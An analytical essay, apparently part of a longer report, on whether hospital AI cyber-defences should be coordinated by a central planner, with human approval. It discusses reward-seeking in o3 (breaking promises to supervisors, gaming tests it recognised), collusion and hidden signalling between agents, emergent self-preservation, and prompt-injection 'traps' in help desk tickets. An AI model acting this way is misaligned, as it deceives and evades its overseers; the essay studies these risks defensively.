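Suppose an intruder who has logged in to the building controls needs 90 seconds to change the air pressure. The hospital's open agency takes 60 seconds to propose plans, 30 to criticize them, 60 for the duty manager to choose one and 20 to carry it out, for a total of 170 seconds. Without the manager it takes 110 seconds, which is still too slow. Removing the critics as well cuts the time to 80 seconds, which meets the deadline but gives up the checks that made the design attractive. Faster models would help, though attackers can use them too.

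The hospital could instead divide its response into a fast, narrow part and a slower, broad one. The building defense could switch the isolation rooms to local control within five seconds and keep them there for ten minutes while the open agency works out what to do next. This approach needs a safe holding action in every domain. Local control of the air pressure may be safe, but locking a surgeon's account during an operation might not be. An intruder could also set off several holds at once, and the hospital would then have to choose between them, which again requires a decision that is both broad and fast.

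If such conflicts are rare, the hospital can manage with holding actions and slower planning, but the case for a unified planner is much stronger if they are common. Neither Drexler nor the critics estimate how often they arise.

### Central and distributed teams of language models

Experiments can at least show whether central coordination improves results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing language models. One was a single agent. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned work to other agents and checked it. In a decentralized team, the agents discussed the problem until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and discussion, and in an independent team the agents didn't communicate. The study covered 260 combinations of organization, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI,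 Google and Anthropic. All five designs had the same tools and total computing budget.

One planner that directs separate defenses is most like the centralized team, while defenses that share reports and agree on a response are more like the decentralized one. A single system that replaced all the defenses would correspond to the single agent. The average success rates on five of the six benchmarks were as follows.

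| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the centralized team scored 27.8% and the single agent scored 34.4%. The single agent's average across all six benchmarks was slightly higher, at 45.5% compared with about 44% for the centralized team.

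The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel before the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft was a short sequence of dependent steps, and the centralized team wasted effort by assigning agents to look up information that was already available. The hospital attack has elements of both. Agents could examine the account, payment and ventilation logs in parallel, but each step of the response depends on the one before. The results suggest using a team to investigate and a single planner to decide the order of the response, although Kim and colleagues didn't test that combination on a security task.

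Central coordination reduced how often agents failed to use previously established information, which bears directly on seams. The failure rate was 8.3% for the centralized team, compared with 11.2% for the decentralized team and 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. But the decentralized team needed 26 turns of reasoning per task and the centralized team 28, compared with about 7 for the single agent. Some of those turns can run in parallel, so the delay wouldn't necessarily be four times as long, but the extra turns are still a problem for a defense that has 90 seconds.

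The most robust finding was that teams help less when a single agent is already good at a task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make the results worse. The strongest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models are much more capable. If the threshold still holds, a single agent will now be the better choice for more tasks, as Shah's view of unified systems would predict. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which treats central and decentralized control as ends of a range, also found that the best arrangement depends on the task.

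None of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks had an opponent trying to mislead the agents, and the agents didn't guard separate domains with separate permissions. The tasks were also text-based and relatively short, so they don't test Ngo's claim about long episodes. Because each task had a definite end, the centralized team's success in financial analysis shows that a coordinator can help with a bounded task, but the study provides no evidence on whether an open-ended goal would make the coordinator better.

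### Distributed network defense in CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a contest between attackers and defenders of a computer network. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain that they designed it to test teams of learning agents because single agents scale poorly to large networks. Five defenders protect seven zones. Each observes only its own part of the network, but all five receive the same score. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes how the simulation also restricts communication between zones as a mission moves through its phases. The score counts penalties, so a result closer to zero is better.

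*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of training the defenders. Its main results are averaged over 100 runs of 500 steps each.

| Design | Standard attacker | Attacker focused on a critical service |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders trained separately | −179.8 | −247.2 |
| Defenders trained with a central critic | −245.7 | −333.0 |
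| Learned skills, fixed rule for choosing between them | −129.5 | −173.2 |
| Learned skills, learned rule for choosing between them | −181.6 | −278.8 |

During training, a central critic uses information about the whole network to evaluate the defenders' moves. After training, each defender acts on its own observations. Singh and colleagues suggest that the defenders did worse with the critic because they couldn't use the shared information effectively when acting separately. This result is evidence about central training and doesn't show how well a planner could direct the defenders during an attack.

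The word "hierarchical" in the paper's title refers to the structure inside each defender, where a master policy chooses between skills such as investigating a machine and repairing it. No commander directs all five defenders. The best design followed a simple hand-written rule, repairing a machine if there were signs of compromise and otherwise investigating. Hand-written rules did well in the competition too. KEEP, the defender in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), learned a separate policy for each part of the network. It was the best entry not based on such rules, but it finished fifth.

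The fixed rule worked less well when Singh and colleagues added the option of blocking traffic between zones, which can stop an attacker but also interrupts legitimate users. Always blocking in response to a given sign was too disruptive, so they had the rule block with a set probability, but training became unstable. The learned rule converged quickly and performed better. This gives some support to the view that trade-offs require more than a playbook, though the learned rule still had a bounded task.

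The simulation's designers had already supplied a common measure of harm. A defense can lose 10 points for a successful attack on the critical service, and it loses between 1 and 3 when a user can't reach a service. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, shows how much such penalties matter. It found a gap of 50.9 points between KEEP and Singh and colleagues' best design. Of these, 40.3 came from a one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine, so most of the apparent difference in skill depended on how the benchmark scored one action. The challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty.

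Rice and colleagues also tested something closer to a central coordinator, a supervisor that could see which machines the attacker really controlled and order the defenders to restore them. Against the standard attacker, it improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points and the other design's by 3.3, though the 3.3-point gain could easily have been chance. An attacker that concentrated on doing damage made both designs' losses about six times as large. The supervisor recovered roughly 67% of the added loss for KEEP and 59% for the other design. It used a fixed rule and a single type of command, so it had no open-ended goal.

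Those gains depended on when the supervisor sent its orders. The simulation silently discards an order if the defender is still busy with an earlier one. When the supervisor ignored this, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP took effect, as did only 35.8% of its orders to the other design. Waiting until each defender was free improved the scores against the more damaging attacker by 173 and 316 points. A hospital's planner could make the same mistake if it ordered the building defense to isolate a room while that defense was still restarting a controller. The planner would need up-to-date information about its own defenses as well as about the intruder.

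The supervisor also had perfect information, which no hospital has. Some of its benefit may have come from knowing where the attacker was, and the defenders might have done nearly as well without a supervisor if they had known this too. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of shared information from the value of central command. It also covers only one domain, with attackers that follow fixed probabilities and don't adapt to the defense. Rice and colleagues know of no organization that uses a response policy learned this way on a live network. A more informative experiment would give every defender the same information, add a central planner in half of the runs, and let the attacker adapt and move between domains whose losses can't be measured in a common unit.

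## How a group of defenses could become an agent without a planner

Ngo's overseer is a separate system, so a hospital could choose not to build one. But the hospital's defenses for accounts, payments and buildings might still share a login, a database and a training process, and those connections alone could lead the group to behave like a single agent.

### Drexler on systems of rational parts

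In Section 6 of his report, Drexler disputes the common assumption that a group of rational AI systems will act as one rational agent. The assumption is appealing partly because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that a system whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some function that assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler points out that even a system that never acts meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once, because neither makes two choices that could be inconsistent. And a group can fail to meet the conditions even if every member meets them.

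Majority voting can give a group of defenses circular preferences, even when each defense ranks its options consistently. Suppose the account defense ranks locking the account first, freezing payments second, and cutting the network link third. The payment defense ranks them freeze, cut, lock, and the building defense ranks them cut, lock, freeze. Two of the three then prefer locking to freezing, two prefer freezing to cutting, and two prefer cutting to locking. No way of scoring the options can match all three majority preferences, so the group isn't maximizing anything.

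Drexler also objects to treating a group of systems as one entity. A client can ask two competing systems the same question and compare their answers, which isn't possible with a single agent.

Drexler concedes that none of this rules out a group becoming an agent. Evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones, so the unintended emergence of agent-like behavior "must be a real concern". In Section 14.8, he adds that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents. He calls for research on how to design stable and transparent collections of services, and on what a collection with unwanted agency would look like.

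The voting example suggests one way a group of defenses could become an agent. Engineers would want to remove the cycle, because a group that keeps changing its response wastes time, and an intruder might learn to trigger the changes. The simplest repair is to score every response on one scale and pick the one with the highest score. The group then maximizes that score, so an ordinary effort to make it consistent has brought it closer to being an agent.

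### Group agents and patchwork AGI

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organizations can be agents. A group agent may represent the world differently from its members and have different motives, according to the summary of their theory in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). A voting procedure is enough to produce the difference in representation. Suppose the hospital locks an account if the caller was an impostor and is still logged in.

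| Defense | Was the caller an impostor? | Is the caller still logged in? | Lock the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | Yes | No | No |
| Building | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also votes against locking the account, which the rule requires when both conditions hold. If the group instead votes only on the conditions and applies the rule, it locks the account, although two of its three members would not. The group has then reached a conclusion of its own by staying consistent. It doesn't yet have a motive, which would have to steer its actions toward the same end across many cases.

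Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with what a group can do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In their example, one agent produces a financial report by having a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the analysis. Shared communication standards let agents find and use one another's skills, so the group could gain new abilities gradually, or suddenly when better software for assigning tasks arrives. The group might have no central coordinator. People could also be part of the patchwork if the network sets the objectives and gives them narrow jobs, as when an engineer gets a ticket to close a damper without learning why.

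The case for the hypothesis is mainly economic, because specialized agents are often cheaper than one very capable model. Tomašev and colleagues also noted that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Current models have passed that limit, which makes a patchwork less necessary than it seemed in 2025. More importantly for the hospital, the hypothesis is about the range of tasks a network can do, and a network could do almost anything without pursuing a goal of its own.

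The proposed safeguards come in four layers:

- Market design. Agents trade services inside a controlled environment, with an unforgeable identity for each agent, a tamper-proof log and circuit breakers that slow or halt activity when it surges.
- Baseline safety for each agent, including resistance to hostile inputs and a reliable way to stop it.
- Monitoring and oversight. Software watches the pattern of communication for "intelligence cores", meaning stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, and trained people can intervene.
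- Regulation, including legal liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one party can accumulate.

Some of these measures suit a hospital poorly. The controlled environment is supposed to keep agents away from critical infrastructure, but the defenses' job is to protect that infrastructure. Heavy traffic between the account and payment defenses may only mean that many attacks take that path. The requirement for a stop command is more useful, because Tomašev and colleagues extend it to work that an agent has delegated. If the staff switch off the account defense, they also need to find and stop any work it has delegated to the building defense.

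### Measuring whether a group has a goal

One way to tell whether a group has a goal is to see whether the goal predicts its behavior. If the goal *keep our access to the network* predicted the defenses' next moves better than their separate job descriptions did, the hospital would have reason to worry. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

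The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a function that scores outcomes. For every average score the system could achieve, it finds the most random behavior that would achieve it. This produces a family of predictions, covering every level of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. The measure then takes the member of the family that best predicts the system's actual behavior and compares it with a guess that treats all actions as equally likely:

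goal-directedness = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

Suppose the account and payment defenses each block activity in half of all suspicious cases, and in every case exactly one of them blocks. Each defense's record looks like a series of coin tosses on its own. The goal is visible only in the joint record, where the defenses use just two of their four possible combinations of actions. The goal "exactly one defense blocks" predicts each of those two with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a random guess, so the pair scores 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms).

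A high score doesn't necessarily indicate danger. Engineers may have written a rule against disrupting staff twice, and a thermostat would score well for keeping a room warm. The measure doesn't distinguish a bounded goal from an open-ended one, so the hospital would have to measure again after a task's stated end.

Measuring a whole system would also require a model of every decision, the information available for each, and the effects of actions the defenses didn't take. Five defenses with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions at every step. The logs would contain only a tiny fraction of these, so the hospital would need a simulator. The hospital would also have to guess which goals to test, and the true one may be missing, as with a list of an intruder's possible goals.

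### Shared credentials

The quickest way to connect five defenses is to give them all the same administrator account. With separate credentials, each defense can act only in its own domain, which makes five combinations of defense and domain. A shared account lets every defense act in all five domains, which makes 25 combinations, including ones nobody decided to allow, such as the payment defense controlling the fans.

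This means mistakes and manipulation can do more harm. Tomašev and colleagues describe traps, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database so that an AI agent will read them and carry them out. An intruder could plant such instructions in a help desk ticket. If the account defense can only lock and unlock accounts, the instructions can't make it do anything else. With the shared login, they could make it change the air pressure on a ward. The log would show only the administrator account, so the staff wouldn't know which defense to stop.

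Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role that determines which commands it can issue and which data it can read. But separate roles achieve little if the building defense carries out every request from the account defense, because the account defense can then use the building defense's authority without having its passwords. Sharing authority through passwords or requests doesn't give the group a goal, but it does mean that a goal that arises in one defense, or that an attacker plants there, can affect the whole hospital.

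### Shared memory

A case file lets a series of short tasks deal with a long campaign, but it can also keep a purpose in effect after the task that created it has ended, even if every task ends on time. Suppose the payment defense writes on Monday, "Keep this account open so that we can watch the intruder," and the staff close the case on Friday. The next week, the account defense reads the note while handling an unrelated alert and leaves a stolen account unlocked.

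An expiry date helps only if the systems can't renew it. If each day's system has a 95% chance of copying the note into a new summary, the note has a 21% chance of lasting 30 days, whatever its original expiry date. Some notes will also last longer because of what they contain. A note that includes the words "do not delete" is more likely to last, even if no system has the goal of keeping it.

Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms. In an economy of AI services, systems that stay useful and avoid breaking themselves will tend to remain in use, so the whole may drift toward self-preservation without any plan. He thinks attributing a will to such a system would be like attributing one to an ecosystem. That seems right, but a hospital that can't get rid of an old instruction has a problem whether or not we say the system has a will.

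Part of Drexler's solution is to separate memory from action. Digital systems store memory in a distinct place, so engineers can control what information each task receives, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. For answering questions, Drexler recommends fixed systems that approach each problem without any history. A defense needs some history, because it has to connect a login in January with a payment in June. The hospital could let the systems store observations but leave instructions to people. "This account logged in from a new machine at four o'clock" is safer to store than "keep this account open". The distinction isn't perfect, because an observation such as "the intruder escaped after both earlier lockouts" is also advice against another lockout.

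### Training on one score

Joint training could supply the goal itself. In separate training, the payment defense improves by catching fraud and the building defense by keeping the air pressure steady. In joint training, the hospital calculates a single score for all the defenses, such as the harm avoided in a simulated month, and adjusts every defense to raise it. If *J* is the score and *θᵢ* stands for the adjustable numbers inside defense *i*, a typical method makes changes in proportion to their effect on the score:

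change in *θᵢ* ∝ ∂*J*/∂*θᵢ*

The same formula describes the training of one neural network with several parts. This is the basis for a conjecture that services trained end to end, meaning together on the final result, amount to one optimizer, even if engineers diagram them separately. The training rewards the payment defense for improving that result rather than for catching fraud itself, so it rewards letting a theft through if a freeze would do more harm elsewhere. Messages can also change meaning, with "suspicious payment" becoming whatever signal gets the other defenses to raise the score.

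A badly chosen score could therefore corrupt the group without obviously corrupting any one member. Suppose the hospital scores the group by how few incidents it records, and the payment defense records one whenever the account defense sends a warning. Training may then teach the account defense to send fewer warnings, while the payment defense still handles every warning correctly.

The conjecture is more convincing as a description of the training than of the finished system. In Section 18, Drexler distinguishes the process that assigns rewards from the system it produces. Rewards adjust the system during training, but the resulting system need not seek or represent them. Drexler also doubts that training a very broad system end to end would benefit anyone, because tasks like driving and conversation have many different aims and engineers can build each skill better separately. In CAGE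 Challenge 4, all five defenders shared a score, yet training them with a central critic made them worse, so a shared score doesn't guarantee that the parts will work as one.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

Whether training can produce a system that pursues its score is partly an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this question in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker acts like a model that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

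To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training instead of the simpler method of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognized a test.

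The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training, while sensitivity to user and developer preferences changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

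The results show that Drexler's distinction between the reward process and its product doesn't always hold. The later version of o3 was a product of training, and its behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The trend varied between evaluations, and the results don't show how o3 would have behaved after safety training.

Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow because working out what a grader wants scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, proposes that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

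Variety in training might favor a general habit over specialized ones because the general habit can be rewarded in every domain. Suppose training consists of 12,000 episodes, all involving payments. A habit that works only for payments and the general habit of working out what the scorer checks can each be rewarded in all 12,000. If the episodes are instead divided equally among six domains, each specialized habit can be rewarded in only 2,000, while the general one can still be rewarded in all 12,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even when it is very rare at the start. The variety needed grows by about the same factor with each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

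This suggests that a single coordinator trained on the hospital's accounts, payments, ventilation and staff schedules would be more likely to learn to seek high scores than separate systems each trained on one domain. That is an inference, since none of these studies trained a security coordinator or a group of defenses. If it is correct, the training that gave the coordinator its breadth could also give it a goal that nobody wrote down. Even with a deadline and a budget in its instructions, it might close alerts too early in every domain because closed alerts had always scored well.

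Rehearsals might not reveal this. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought would look best. Adding more domains to the training is a standard remedy when a system has learned the wrong lesson, but it may not work either, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the scorer will do well in the new domains too. The supplier could run a better check by repeating the experiment with two copies of the coordinator, training them on conflicting accounts of what the hospital's evaluators reward, and comparing their responses to the same simulated attack.

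The hospital could weaken the pressure by training its defenses separately, but it may not control much of their training. If all the defenses run on one general-purpose model, the model's developer has probably already trained it with reinforcement learning in many environments. Every defense would then start with whatever tendency that training produced.

### Collusion between defenses that have to communicate

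In Section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent AI systems from colluding to deceive people. For example, they can give the systems opposing roles and restrict communication between them, and a single honest critic can then expose a deception. Drexler later built these methods into the open agency model. But he developed the argument for systems that answer questions, and joined defenses meet many of the conditions he lists as making collusion easier.

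| Condition that makes collusion easier | The hospital's defenses |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | There may be only three to five |
| Partial collusion is enough | Two silent defenses could hide an attack that passes between them |
| The actors are similar | They may run on the same model |
| They decide repeatedly and can observe one another | The shared picture shows their actions all day |
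| They all know these facts | Their instructions may describe the whole arrangement |

The hospital could buy defenses from several suppliers and add critics whose scores depend on finding mistakes. Communication is harder to restrict, because defenses that couldn't tell one another about a password reset would leave the original gap between them open. But they only need to share facts about the intruder, not their scores or reasoning. The hospital could also replace free text with a form. A choice among 20 standard messages carries at most 4.3 bits of information, although 1,000 messages a day could still encode about 540 characters of hidden text.

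Tomašev and colleagues propose blocking direct calls between some domains and sending requests through a monitored gateway, which deliberately adds friction. If the requests followed a standard form, ordinary software could check them almost instantly. A gateway that had to interpret free text or wait for a person might be too slow to stop an intruder who needs only 90 seconds.

None of these measures prevents systems from settling into a harmful pattern without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents in simulated markets divided up the products or reduced competition without being told to, as each pursued its assigned goal. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market.

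The hospital's defenses could gradually stop raising alarms in the same way. Suppose each gains 1 point for an alarm that another defense confirms, loses 10 for an alarm that none confirms, and scores 0 for staying quiet. Raising an alarm improves a defense's expected score only if the chance of confirmation is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Once the others are quiet, each defense scores best by staying quiet too, even during a real attack. Drexler's diverse suppliers wouldn't help much, because any system trained on that score could learn to stay quiet.

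Pierucci and colleagues would therefore use explicit rules, monitoring and penalties to change the agents' incentives while they are running. In this example, the hospital could penalize unconfirmed alarms less heavily, though it would get more false alarms. It could also keep one critic outside the group, with access to the raw logs and proposed actions but not to the defenses' messages or shared memory. The critic would need a different supplier and a score that didn't depend on agreeing with the defenses. It would take longer to understand an attack, because it would have to work out for itself what the defenses had already told one another.

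## Whether people can approve actions in time

A hospital's most independent critic is a person, such as the duty manager. If the manager must approve every disruptive action, they can weigh a stolen payment against a patient's safety case by case, and no system needs to put a value on avoiding an infection. Each system can just recommend actions. But this works only if the manager can respond before the damage is done.

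### The time condition

Real-time approval is possible when

detection + explanation + decision + execution < time to irreversible harm

Detection is the time from the intruder's first harmful step to the alarm. Explanation is the time it takes to tell the manager what is happening and what the options are. The manager then decides, and the defenses carry out the decision.

Suppose an intruder in the ventilation controls needs 10 minutes to do irreversible harm. Detection takes 1 minute, explanation 2, the decision 5 and execution 1, so the response is complete after 9 minutes, just in time. If the response also cuts the finance network, the finance director has to approve it too, which takes another 5 minutes and makes the response 4 minutes too late. An engineer responsible only for the building could have acted in time, but joining the two domains through human approval added too much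 delay.

The hospital could ask both people at once. If each has an 80% chance of answering within 5 minutes, and their delays are independent, the chance of getting both approvals in time is 64%. Requiring a third approver who is equally likely to answer lowers the chance of timely approval to 51%. Letting either of the original two approve alone raises it to 96%, but the finance director might then authorize something without understanding its effect on patients.

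Faster software would shorten only part of the delay. If detection, explanation and execution took 10 seconds each, the total would fall from 9 minutes to 5.5, and the manager's decision would take 5 of those minutes. The Air Force's DASH tools produced plans in seconds, which suggests that human decisions will account for a growing share of the delay.

The hospital can also try to increase the time available. A bank may be able to recall a redirected payment hours later, so a finance director has plenty of time to think. There is less time with an isolation room, although a mechanical limit on how far the fans can slow down might extend it from 10 minutes to 30.

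### How fast intrusions spread

Security companies often report breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine they compromise to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) gives 34 minutes, based on its customers' incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) instead covers the time from entry to data theft. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, for how quickly the criminals who break in hand their access to a second group.

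| Source | Evidence | Typical time | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Observations by its threat hunters and analysts | 29 minutes to reach a second machine (average) | 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | Its customers' incidents | 34 minutes to reach a second machine (average) | 4 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 major incidents | Not given | 72 minutes from entry to data theft |
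| Mandiant, in Kutscher | More than 500,000 hours of investigations | 22 seconds from entry to hand-off (median) | Not given |

The figures vary partly because each company sees different victims. Palo Alto Networks' fastest cases took 72 minutes to reach data theft, while ReliaQuest had one that took 6 minutes and CrowdStrike had one in which the theft began within 4 minutes. The 22 seconds measures the hand-off from one group of attackers to another, which can happen before any damage occurs. Kutscher explains that the hand-off can be almost immediate because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. All four companies sell security services, and they can time only the intrusions that somebody discovered.

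Other evidence points to slower attacks. The median dwell time Mandiant reported, which is how long intruders were present before anyone noticed, rose from 11 days to 14. A hospital that detected such an intruder early could have days to investigate. Kutscher declined to call 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concluded that the hype about AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

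However, Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many attacks by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an agent about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In one campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organizations, an agent switched tactics 29 seconds after a defense blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

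Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The hospital's 9-minute response would have finished before that attack did, but the 14-minute version would not. A decoy is built to attract attacks, so an agent may meet less resistance there than in a real network. Some AI-assisted attacks are also much slower. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion into a company's network that took hours.

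CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in 1 minute, investigate it in 10 and fix it in 60. When the company first published a breakout time in 2018, the average was 118 minutes, so a team that met the target would usually finish before the intruder reached a second machine. The average is now 29 minutes, so the intruder usually gets there in less than half the time allowed for the fix. Meyers calls the rule "kind of dead", and CrowdStrike is also moving away from breakout time. Time to harm would be a more useful measure for the hospital. It depends on the hospital's own equipment, so staff would learn more from a rehearsal than from an industry average.

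The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit, published its response times after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. According to Columbus, DIVD took 19 minutes on average to detect the activity, 19 hours to mount a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack. The agents had gained full control of the help desk server "in seconds", according to a DIVD statement quoted in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026). The 19 minutes may not be counted from the break-in, because Columbus dates the attack to September 21 and Muncaster says DIVD noticed it on September 24.

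Most of DIVD's delay came from people having to get together and agree on a plan. A hospital with staff on duty all night should do much better, but it may still lose time working out what has happened. Palo Alto Networks found that 87% of the intrusions it investigated involved several kinds of system, such as laptops, cloud services and user accounts. The evidence was often in the logs, but teams had to piece it together from separate sources during the attack. A shared view of that evidence would shorten that step. DIVD also credits the separation between parts of its network with keeping the agents from going deeper, which gave its volunteers more time.

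### Too many options to read

Approval is also limited by how much people can read. In an hour of DASH-2, a single company's tool produced 6,000 options. At 30 seconds per option, one person would need 50 hours to read them all. Even the 300 or so options for a single problem would take two and a half hours.

The attacker's speed creates a similar problem. If the hospital's defenses proposed one action for each of an attacking agent's 1,500 commands an hour, and each proposal took 30 seconds to review, reviewing one hour's proposals would take 12.5 hours, so the hospital would need 13 people to keep up with one agent.

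Something therefore has to filter the options. Suppose the software shows the duty manager the best 3 of 300. If all 300 were equally likely at the start, singling out one would take 8.2 bits of information. Narrowing the 300 to 3 supplies 6.6 of those bits, and the manager's final choice among the 3 supplies the other 1.6. By this measure, the software makes about 80% of the choice.

The filter also needs a way to rank options. If it ranks them by money saved, the manager may never see the plan that protects the isolation rooms. If it ranks them by total expected harm, it needs the same exchange rate between dollars and infections that a unified planner would need. The hospital wanted the manager to decide how to weigh savings against infections, but either ranking applies a weighting before the manager sees any options.

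The hospital could require the three options to differ in what they sacrifice, for example the best plan for patients, the best for the hospital's finances and the least disruptive. The manager would then make the most important trade-off. After an attack, staff could also check a random sample of the plans the filter dropped, which would improve the filter for the next attack. If 10% of the dropped plans were better than anything the manager saw, a sample of 20 would include at least one 88% of the time.

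### Automation bias

A manager who answers in time may still approve a bad plan because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed the mistake.

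Experts are susceptible to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
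| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice, but even the most experienced group made the wrong decision more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. A systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by only 26% on average, compared with no advice.

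A second approver may not help. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automated aid missed and to follow its mistakes. Training people about this bias reduced how often they followed the aid's mistakes, but not how often they missed problems it had missed. In the hospital, a second approval could therefore add 5 minutes without catching more errors. A second approver would be more useful if they knew something the first did not, such as which patients were in the isolation rooms.

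None of these experiments involved an attack on several domains, and students in a simulator have less at stake than a duty manager. But a manager with 5 minutes and no other source of information would be in a worse position than the students, who could check the gauges.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, based on how the jet was flying. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly.

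The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they were working without their own communications equipment, which limited what they knew about nearby aircraft. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The crew decided in time, but they had little to base their decision on except the system's classification.

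On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew followed an order to make their launchers ready. This step was not meant as approval to shoot, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

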